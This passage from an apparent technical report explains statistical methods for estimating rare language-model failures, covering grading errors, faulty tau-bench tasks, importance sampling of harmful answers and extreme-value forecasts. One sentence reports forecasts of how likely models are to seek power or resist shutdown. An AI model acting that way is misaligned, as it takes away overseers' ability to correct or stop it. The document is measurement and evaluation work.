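where ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth about 545 independent ones. Paraphrases of one question, turns in one conversation and cases that an author made from one template form clusters in the same way.

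Failures can be very concentrated. Kim and colleagues took school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In three of their examples, a single input value accounted for most of a model's failures:

- In a problem about sweetened coffee, 86 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the recipe used one part of water, which the model wrongly converted from cups to teaspoons.
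- In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.
- In a problem about fruit, 81 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35.

These are small models, and the researchers took a majority vote over several answers, which removes many random errors and leaves the systematic ones. Random versions of the golf-ball problem provide independent evidence about that problem, but even 10,000 of them provide little evidence about how the model handles other problems. If the versions left out 2/7, the test would miss most of the failures. Kim and colleagues use this concentration of failures to estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples.

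Repeated runs still help distinguish chance failures from hard questions, but the confidence interval has to account for clustering. A bootstrap should redraw whole questions with all their runs, or whole users with all their requests. Redrawing single answers would make the interval too narrow whenever answers within a cluster tend to succeed or fail together.

### How wrong grades collect at the bottom

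A good answer that a grader wrongly marks as a failure gets one of the lowest scores in the test. If 5 per cent of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 0 on those questions and 1 on the rest. Its mean score is 0.95, but the average of its lowest 5 per cent of scores is 0, even though all of those answers are correct.

With the same grader, a better model will have a larger share of false failures among its recorded failures. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 100,000 cases, and the grader catches all 100 but also rejects 1 per cent of the good answers. It will record 1,099 failures, of which 999, or 91 per cent, are grading errors. If a weaker model fails on 10,000 cases, the same grader will record 10,900 failures, of which 900, or about 8 per cent, are grading errors.

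Repeated attempts compound these errors. If a grader wrongly counts 1 per cent of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. A model that never gives harmful help would then have a measured per-goal attack success rate of 63 per cent. Checking the grader on single replies would show only the 1 per cent error rate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking the best of many replies amplifies false positives, and they recommend validating the complete procedure, including the selection.

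Grading errors lower pass^k by the same arithmetic. If a grader wrongly fails 1 per cent of good runs, an agent that never makes a mistake will have a pass^20 of only 82 per cent.

### The faulty tasks in tau-bench

The airline set of tau-bench, a customer-service test, has 50 tasks, and 24 of them have known faults. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand for *SABER*. In one faulty task, the airline's policy allowed compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

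Many of the instructions to the simulated customer were also vague. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks they lacked necessary detail, for example by telling the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account held two. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, filled in the instructions and ran three models on both versions, three times each:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
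|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, the six-point spread on the original tasks could easily be chance, but the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 on the corrected tasks is much less likely to be. Some of the gain comes from the clearer instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answer keys. When Cuadron and colleagues wrote, the newer tau²-bench had inherited the same airline and retail problems.

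Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks instead of repairing them. HAL, Princeton's public leaderboard for agents, shows results for 13 agents on each set. On its *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks, accuracy averaged 44.4 per cent and ranged from 21.3 to 58.8. On the 26 clean tasks, it averaged 62.0 per cent and ranged from 32.1 to 83.1. If the same 13 agents were tested on both sets, they passed only about a quarter of their runs on the faulty tasks.

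The correction affected some measures much more than others. Calibration, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, rose from an average of 0.54 to 0.68. Rabanser and colleagues expected this, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Outcome consistency averaged 0.52 on both sets. Failing a task every time also counts as consistent, so an impossible task can raise this measure while lowering accuracy.

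A second audit found nearly the same number of faulty tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty before they learned of the earlier review. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Since the faulty tasks were half of the set, the agents' average pass^5 on them must have been about 1.6 per cent. About 62 per cent of the original pass^5 failures were therefore on tasks that the auditors judged faulty.

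The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Twenty were faulty according to both and nine according to only one, so even careful people disagree about what counts as a fair task. Kirgis and colleagues began their search for faulty tasks with those that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. This is a sensible place to look for wrong answer keys, but a task that is merely hard can fit the same pattern, and removing it would inflate the agents' scores.

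Benchmarks can also count failures as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 131 airline runs that the benchmark had passed but an automated judge had flagged for breaking procedure, for example by misstating the airline's rules or taking actions they forbid. Of these, 63 came from Mistral-Large-3, 36 from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 32 from GPT-5. The researchers reviewed all 131 by hand and traced a few to flaws in the benchmark. The rest were failures that a tester would miss by reading only the runs marked as failed.

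### Checking the worst cases by hand

The tail is small, so people can often regrade all of it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) offers a scheme for sorting the recorded failures of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The four categories are a genuine failure, a good result that the grader rejected, a broken task, and a record too poor to judge. Only genuine failures go on to a diagnosis of what the agent did wrong.

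Two language models from different companies first labelled 150 runs without seeing each other's answers. People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a random sample of 30 on which they agreed. The sample is important because two models can make the same mistake. In the tau-bench audit, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that people judged faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. The models were useful for finding tasks that might be faulty, but deleting every flagged task would have removed 12 sound tasks with GPT-5 or 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

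Regrading only the lowest scores pushes the result upwards, because it can find good answers with bad grades but not bad answers with good grades. For the medicines model, a pharmacist might regrade the 100 lowest-scoring of 2,000 answers and a random 100 of the other 1,900, without seeing the original scores. If two of the random 100 are dangerous, then about 38 of the 1,900 answers above the tail probably are too. The true number could be much lower or higher because the sample is small, but ignoring those answers would be a mistake.

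If 30 of the worst 100 answers were wrongly graded and are actually good, the next 30 in the ranking move into the worst five per cent, and the pharmacist needs to check those as well. She can stop when the newly added answers contain no grading errors.

### Confirming a worst case on fresh data

Regrading doesn't remove the bias from choosing the lowest of many results, but testing on fresh data does. In the example with 20 equal groups, the lowest might score 82 per cent. If the tester collects 200 new cases for that group alone, its score will usually be between 86 and 94 per cent, and the apparent problem disappears. If it stays near 82 per cent, the gap is very probably real. Because the tester chose the group before collecting the new cases, they don't have to adjust the new result for the other 19.

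When new cases are hard to collect, the tester can split the existing ones, choosing the worst group on one half and measuring its accuracy on the other. This avoids selection bias but leaves less data for each step, so it works poorly when a group has only 50 cases.

A tester can check a single bad input by running it again. If the tester tried ten wordings once each and picked the lowest-scoring one, its original score is partly bad luck. Fifty new runs of that wording would give a fair estimate of how well the model handles it, if the tester leaves out the original run. New runs can't expose a wrong answer key, because the model will fail every time, so the tester should check the key first.

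## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of about 10 per cent takes about 100 observed failures, as the previous section explained. That means about a million random draws for a failure with a probability of one in 10,000, and about 100 million for one with a probability of one in a million.

Engineers and statisticians have several ways to estimate rare failures with fewer samples. In importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and subset simulation, the tester samples more heavily where failures are likely, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. With extreme value theory, the tester uses the worst cases in a moderate sample to estimate how bad the worst cases would be in a much larger sample.

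### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws from a substitute that fails more often than the model under test. Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test (the target) produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the substitute (the proposal) does. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

failure probability = the sum of p(x) × h(x) = the sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

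The second form is an average over the proposal's outputs, so the tester can estimate it from n draws x₁ to x_n from the proposal:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Each draw x has weight p(x) / q(x). If the proposal produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the target does, that answer has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can.

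Suppose a model that answers questions about medicines gives a dangerous answer to one particular question once in 10,000 tries. Most of the dangerous answers confuse two units, and the rest name the wrong drug.

| Answer | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9999 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Wrong unit | 0.00008 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Wrong drug | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

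In 900 draws, the proposal produces about 90 dangerous answers, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is 90 × 0.001 / 900, or 0.0001, with a relative error of about 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need about a million draws to reach the same relative error.

The saving is this large because the proposal makes both kinds of dangerous answer 1,000 times as common. Suppose instead that it still failed 10 per cent of the time, but gave the wrong unit with probability 0.0998 and the wrong drug with probability 0.0002. About 84 per cent of 900-draw tests would then contain no wrong-drug answer and would typically give a precise-looking estimate of about 0.00008. In the other tests, a single wrong-drug answer would have a weight of 0.1 and more than double the estimate. The estimate would still be right on average, but its relative error would be about 48 per cent, and reducing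 that to 10 per cent would take about 20,500 draws.

A grading mistake can distort the estimate even more. If the grader wrongly fails one sound answer among the 900, that answer's weight of 1.11 raises the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.0013. Such mistakes bias plain sampling just as much on average, but here the tester can look for them by rereading the failures with the highest weights.

### Harmful answers from small models

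Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the 313 undisguised harmful requests from the start of this report. In that earlier test, plain sampling of 10,000 random answers per request, instead of taking the most probable answer, raised the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully from 1.6 to 74.0 per cent. The share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B, an open model. The test took more than three million answers per model.

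The researchers' proposal was an altered version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. They sampled answers from the proposal and weighted each one by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it, so small differences between the models compound over a long answer. If the proposal gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability 2 per cent higher than the target does, the weight is 1/1.02^300, or about 0.003. A proposal that differs too much from the target produces very uneven weights, so the researchers chose theirs to keep the error of the estimates low.

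With 1,000 weighted draws per request, most estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 plain draws. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which the researchers measured on 20 leading questions each. Its advantage over plain sampling was largest for the rarest bad answers.

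The plain samples were a weak standard for checking estimates of the rarest failures. If the probability of failure is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, but 37 per cent of such samples contain none. The researchers excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison, so it gives little evidence of the method's accuracy where plain sampling finds nothing.

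They also had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst rewording. Ten thousand plain draws are far too few to check the lower figure, but plain sampling did confirm that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers much more often than the originals. In 100 tries at each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original wordings and 61 per cent of the worst rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk from the same request worded differently.

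The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on closed models. The experiments covered only single replies from small models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but haven't tested this.

### The cross-entropy method

When failures depend mainly on the input, the tester needs a proposal for inputs. The cross-entropy method is a way to learn one from the failures themselves. Kim and colleagues applied it to the school mathematics problems whose failures, as an earlier section described, cluster on a few values such as the fraction 2/7. Each problem is a template with slots for names and numbers, and in the original distribution every combination of values is equally likely. The method has four steps:

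1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, which at first is the original distribution, and run the model on them.
2. Keep the inputs on which the model fails. If there are none, leave the proposal unchanged and draw another batch.
3. For each slot, calculate what share of the failures has each value. Weight each failure by p/q, so that values don't look worse merely because the proposal now favours them.
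4. Move the proposal's probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat.

Suppose one slot in a question about medicines is the patient's weight, with ten equally likely values, and 80 per cent of failures involve a patient who weighs two kilograms. The first update raises the probability of that weight from 0.10 to 0.17. If its share of failures stays at 80 per cent, the probability reaches about 0.56 after ten rounds.

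The researchers stopped after ten rounds and then did importance sampling from a mixture, with 10 to 50 per cent of the draws coming from the original distribution and the rest from the proposal. Including the original distribution caps the weights, so that with 10 per cent mixed in, no weight can exceed 10.

The table shows how many times fewer inputs the method needed than plain sampling to get an equally narrow confidence interval, with 10 per cent of the original distribution mixed in. The reduction varied widely. A failure means that the majority vote over several of the model's answers was wrong.

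| Model and problem | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, length of a fish | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, length of a fish | 0.96 | 4.05 | 5.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. Voting removes random errors, and most of the remaining failures on the fruit problem involved one multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in only about one in 540 versions. Once the proposal concentrated on it, few draws were wasted. On the popcorn problem, the failures were more common and more spread out, and the method saved nothing. The failure rate also depends on the number of votes, so a user who asks once and takes the first answer faces a different rate. On the fruit problem, Gemini's rate was 0.87 per cent with four votes and 0.095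 per cent with sixteen.

The savings are also best cases. For each comparison, the researchers tried several batch sizes, kept those whose intervals contained the true rate about 99 per cent of the time, and reported the largest saving. They knew the true rate from a billion redraws of stored answers. A tester with a new model doesn't know the true rate, so can't tell which batch size gives trustworthy intervals.

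This precision makes it possible to compare models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On the fish problem, all three models were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time with 16 votes, but their failure rates were 0.025 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033 per cent for Gemini and 0.061 per cent for Qwen. The 99 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. But this ranking applies only to that problem. On one about rolling dice, Gemini failed 0.3 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-20b 2.6 per cent and Qwen 7.2 per cent. The uniform distribution is also artificial, since it includes versions of the fish problem with a dolphin more than 1,000 feet long.

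The method needs some failures to start with. The researchers found none in about 100,000 versions for gpt-oss-20b on four of the nine problems and for Gemini on five, and left these cases out of the main comparison. The method can also concentrate on the failures it has found and miss others. Suppose another kind of failure has a probability of one in 100,000 under the original distribution, and the learned proposal avoids it. If 10 per cent of 100,000 draws come from the original distribution, the expected number of such failures is 0.1, so about 90 per cent of tests will contain none. In those tests, the confidence interval will not show that this kind of failure was missed.

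### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Some failures come in degrees. An answer may recommend slightly too much of a drug, twice the right dose or ten times the right dose. Subset simulation uses these degrees as steps. If F₁ to F_m are increasingly severe events, and each one includes the next, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_(m−1))

A probability of one in 10,000 can be the product of four probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate.

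Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation in RareTrap, a method that requires only a model's replies. They tested it on two costly faults, answers that run on far too long and answers that repeat themselves. Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, shows how it works. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, which had at least 492 tokens. They made small random changes to these prompts to get 900 new ones, and kept a change only if the answer was still at least 492 tokens long. The longest 100 answers in the new set of 1,000 had at least 1,022 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 2,243 tokens. In the last set, 233 of the 1,000 answers reached the target of 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was

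0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer. If the draws within each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 17 per cent, and plain sampling would need about 140,000 prompts to match it. The real error is larger, because the new prompts resemble the ones they came from.

The researchers compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four settings. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the plain sample's 95 per cent confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they tested. They also warn that ties, such as many answers of the same length, can bias the estimates.

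These probabilities don't measure how often models fail in real use, because the prompts are unlike anything users send. Software makes each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into 40 tokens, using a second, usually smaller, language model's representation of its vocabulary. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the starting prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts it received, and it would be useless if ordinary questions had the same effect.

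The estimates depend on which model supplies the vocabulary for the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5 per cent of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93 per cent of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Testing every model on the same prompts allows a fair comparison on those prompts, but the size of the difference may not hold for other prompts. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was about 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to repeat itself severely when the prompts used Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary, and about seven times as likely when they used Qwen2.5-0.5B's.

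Subset simulation works well only if severe failures lie near milder ones. Suppose that a severe failure has a probability of one in 10,000 and that slight changes to the prompts that cause it give normal answers. The first 1,000 prompts then have only about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it. If none does, later rounds will mostly test variations of other prompts and may never reach it. Pass-or-fail grades rule out the method when the failure is rare, because they provide no intermediate steps.

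### Forecasting from the highest risks

A developer who has tested only 1,000 requests may also want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this using the elicitation probability, the probability that a model produces a given behaviour when sampled on one fixed input. Elicitation probabilities can show that one input is 1,000 times as likely as another to cause a failure, even if neither has caused one yet, whereas a single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time.

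Low elicitation probabilities can add up to a high overall risk, just as a one-in-a-million failure becomes likely over a million requests. When a few inputs are much riskier than the rest, they account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set of inputs.

They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially as the value rises. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

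ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher ψ means a higher risk. If S(ψ) is the share of inputs with a score above ψ, the Gumbel pattern implies that, for high scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line with a negative slope a. The researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one input in n should exceed is then −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose that the riskiest 1 per cent of 1,000 inputs have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest single input has 10^−4. Going from the riskiest in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. On the straight line, each further factor of ten reduces it by a third again. The forecast is therefore about 10^−2.67, or 0.002, for the riskiest of 10,000 inputs and about 10^−1.78, or 0.017, for the riskiest of 100,000.

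Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological subjects. They generated up to 100,000 requests on each subject, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one fixed harmful sentence, whose probability they could compute without sampling. They compared the results with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

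| Forecast of the highest risk | Straight line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72 per cent of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the forecast errors themselves have a bad tail.

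The straight-line forecasts were more often too high than too low, which is the safer direction for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Overestimates can still lead to poor decisions. When the researchers used forecasts to choose which of two models should write attacks, the forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, and more so the further ahead they went. The researchers picked the better model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the more common winner. When the models' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the choice was right 79 per cent of the time.

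Results were better when the elicitation probabilities were higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for a forecast that the highest risk would stay the same after the test. High probabilities leave less room for error on this scale, since none can exceed 1. The researchers also had models choose between two actions under 100,000 different sets of instructions, and forecast how likely the models were to seek power or resist being shut down. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten.

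Angell and colleagues offer a simpler forecast that doesn't assume a straight line. If F(t) is the share of tested requests with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds t is 1 − F(t)^n. This worked well on their rewordings, but they split these at random between the test and new sets, so almost every original request had versions in both. The formula also gives a zero chance that any new request exceeds the highest elicitation probability in the test, because F(t) is 1 at that value.

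### How much a sample can show about the shape of the tail

The straight line holds only if the tail has a particular shape. Statisticians describe that shape by the tail index, ξ. Let S be a severity score and u a high threshold. For many distributions, the scores beyond the threshold approximately follow

P(S − u > y, given S > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential decline that Jones and colleagues assume for their scores. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which extreme values are much more common, and a negative ξ means that the scores have an upper limit. With σ = 1, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than 10 is about 0.00005 if ξ is 0 and 0.028 if ξ is 0.5. If ξ is −0.2, it is zero, because no score can exceed the threshold by more than 5.

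Zhou tested whether the tail index reveals differences between language models that don't show up in the mean or the tail average. In a pilot, the small model Qwen2.5-3B completed 2,000 prompts, once normally and once with random noise added to its internal representation of the text, and a program rated how toxic the completions were. The estimated tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

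The pilot used only the most toxic 5 per cent of its results, or 100 per condition. For m results beyond the threshold, the standard error of the tail index ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m, so the difference of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.26. A test of whether the formula fitted the pilot data did not detect a poor fit. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 with 80 per cent probability takes at least 1,570 results beyond the threshold per condition, which requires about 31,400 prompts per condition. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many prompts, or about 125,600.

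Even the estimates from 30,000 prompts were misleading, because the toxicity ratings run from 0 to 1, and a score with an upper limit cannot have the very heavy tail that a tail index near 1 implies. Zhou converted each rating s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and looked at the most toxic 1 per cent. The tail indices of four models then lay between −0.18 and 0, so their tails were light.

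The choice of threshold nearly produced another false finding. At one of five thresholds, two models appeared to differ by 0.139, but the estimate for one of them changed too much at neighbouring thresholds to trust. No pair of models passed all of Zhou's checks. Only one pair was similar enough in mean and tail average to test the idea properly, so a real difference could still exist elsewhere.

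The light tails are mildly encouraging for the straight-line forecast, but they concern toxicity ratings, not elicitation probabilities, and a different scale. Ten scores are far too few to check the assumption directly. For ξ near 0 and ten results, the standard error is about 0.32. In the example above, where the riskiest 1 per cent of inputs start at 10^−6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4, tails with other shapes fit those two points equally well:

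| Tail index | Forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of about 75, although the data can't distinguish between the three shapes. A developer who uses the straight line could publish all three figures instead of only the middle one.

### What each method can miss

| Method | What it requires | What has to be true | Typical error |
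|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The probability of each draw under target and proposal | The proposal produces every kind of failure often enough | Too low, with a narrow interval |
| Cross-entropy method | Inputs with adjustable parts, and some early failures | Failures cluster on a few values | Little saving, or a missed cluster |
| Subset simulation | A graded measure of severity | Severe failures lie near milder ones | Too low, if a severe failure stands alone |
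| Extreme value forecast | Elicitation probabilities for many inputs | The tail keeps its shape beyond the sample | Too high or too low, sometimes by several powers of ten |

A tester can catch some of these errors by repeating importance sampling with a different proposal, restarting subset simulation from new prompts, or holding back part of the data to check a forecast. If the results disagree by more than their stated errors, something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because two proposals can miss the same failure.

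None of these checks helps with failures on inputs that the tester's distribution leaves out. A tester who samples only typed questions might use importance sampling to show that a medicines model fails on one in a million of them. If one request in 1,000 comes with a scanned prescription and the model misreads 5 per cent of the scans, the overall failure rate is about 51 per million. Estimating the rate for typed questions more precisely would hardly change that figure.

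Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. They suggest updating the forecasts with live requests, which would reduce the problem only after release. A deliberate search for failures can reveal kinds of input that nobody had thought to include in the test.

The tester can read a random sample of real requests, check whether the test includes each kind, and so put an upper limit on the share of requests that the test doesn't cover. This takes less work than looking for failures, because nobody has to run the model or grade its answers. If the test already includes every kind found in a sample of 3,000 requests, the uncovered share is probably below 0.1 per cent, by the rule of three. That would still allow 1,000 failures per million requests if the model failed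 on every uncovered one. Ruling out more than one failure per million in this way would take a sample of about three million requests.

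## When the tail says more than the average

Tail statistics need larger tests and more careful grading than averages do and, for the rarest failures, assumptions that are hard to check. The case for using them anyway rests on four premises, about harm, volume, repetition and attackers, each of which supports a different statistic.

### What each premise supports

Harm often grows faster than error. Suppose one model gets every dose wrong by 10 per cent, while another gets 99 doses in 100 exactly right and recommends ten times the right dose once. The average error is 10 per cent for the first model and 9 per cent for the second, but if harm grows with the square of the error, the second model does 81 times as much harm. This is a reason to use the tail average rather than a percentile, because the tail average reflects how bad the worst answers are. The mean is enough where harm is proportional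 to error, as when every mistake takes a clerk the same five minutes to fix.

A high volume of requests makes rare failures almost certain. This is a reason to estimate the failure probability itself, or an upper bound on it, because such failures barely change the usual tail statistics. If one score in a million falls from 1 to 0, the average of the worst five per cent falls by only 0.00002. But volume by itself is a weak argument for tail metrics, because it multiplies the benefits along with the failures, and the expected number of failures is just the mean failure rate times the number of requests. Volume matters most when a single failure, such as a leaked customer database, is so serious that no number of good answers can make up for it.

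Failures can also recur for the same people or tasks. Worst-group accuracy and per-user percentiles suit failures that affect the same people, and pass^k suits a task that someone has to repeat. Switching to another model may not help these users. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one. If each model had independently been wrong on 20 per cent of questions, all 15 would have been wrong on about one question in 30 billion.

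Attackers choose their inputs. An input that ordinary users send once in a billion requests adds almost nothing to the average failure rate, but someone who profits from the failure can send it every time. This is a reason to measure the attack success rate, or robust accuracy where the tester can state precisely what the attacker may change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) accordingly counts adversarial conditions among the operating conditions that a reliability claim has to specify. The reason is weak if nobody gains from a failure and no outsider can get text to the model.

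### Do averages hide robustness?

Even if all four premises hold, separate tail tests would help little in choosing between models if the model with the best average always had the best tail. Pan and colleagues write that average benchmark accuracy measures a system's capability but doesn't quantify its reliability. The older evidence is mixed on whether a better average usually comes with a better tail.

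In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of their training examples. On the ordinary test, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19, although guessing would have given 50. Such pairs were presumably too rare in the ordinary test to affect its average much.

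Work on images suggests the opposite. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers on a standard set of photographs and on sets collected differently. Among models with no special training for robustness, accuracy on the standard set explained between 83 and almost 100 per cent of the variation in accuracy on four new sets.

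Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern across more than 3,000 trained models. One of their tests used the satellite images from *WILDS*, where the score is accuracy on the worst of five regions. Across 162 models, ordinary accuracy explained 98 per cent of the variation in worst-region accuracy, on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 1. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a good guide to which models would do better, but it overstated how well they would do, because accuracy dropped on the new images.

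Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data, but there are exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals had between about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, and 95 per cent accuracy at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the right answer can reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on new data.

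These results are compatible because the studies compared different ranges of models. The image studies compared weak classifiers with strong ones, so ordinary accuracy could account for large differences between them. McCoy's copies were all within 1.2 points of one another. A buyer choosing among the top three models on a leaderboard is closer to McCoy's situation.

### Evidence from current models

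Studies of language models from the past two years show the same difference between wide and narrow comparisons. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* ranked 34 models on the original questions of six tests and on reworded versions, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Tau was above 0.9 on every test, so the rankings agreed on at least about 95 per cent of pairs. But the models' average scores ranged from 24 to 87 per cent, which made most pairs easy to order, and the study used typical rewordings rather than the worst ones.

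*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variation in leading models' scores across benchmarks. This finding is weaker evidence about tails, because benchmark scores are usually averages.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave more than twenty models several wordings of each question and calculated the share of questions that each model got right in every wording. Across all the models, ranking by this share agreed well with ranking by ordinary accuracy, with a tau between 0.83 and 0.93 depending on the test. But in 40 of the 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within three points of each other, the more accurate model had the lower share, and in 16 the difference was statistically significant.

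Some of this conflict is unavoidable when models have the same average over wordings. If a user tries two random wordings, the chance that both succeed plus the chance that at least one succeeds always equals twice the average, so the model more likely to succeed on both is less likely to succeed on at least one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the averages of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by no more than 0.1 points, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead on getting all five wordings right and 9.3 points behind on getting at least one right.

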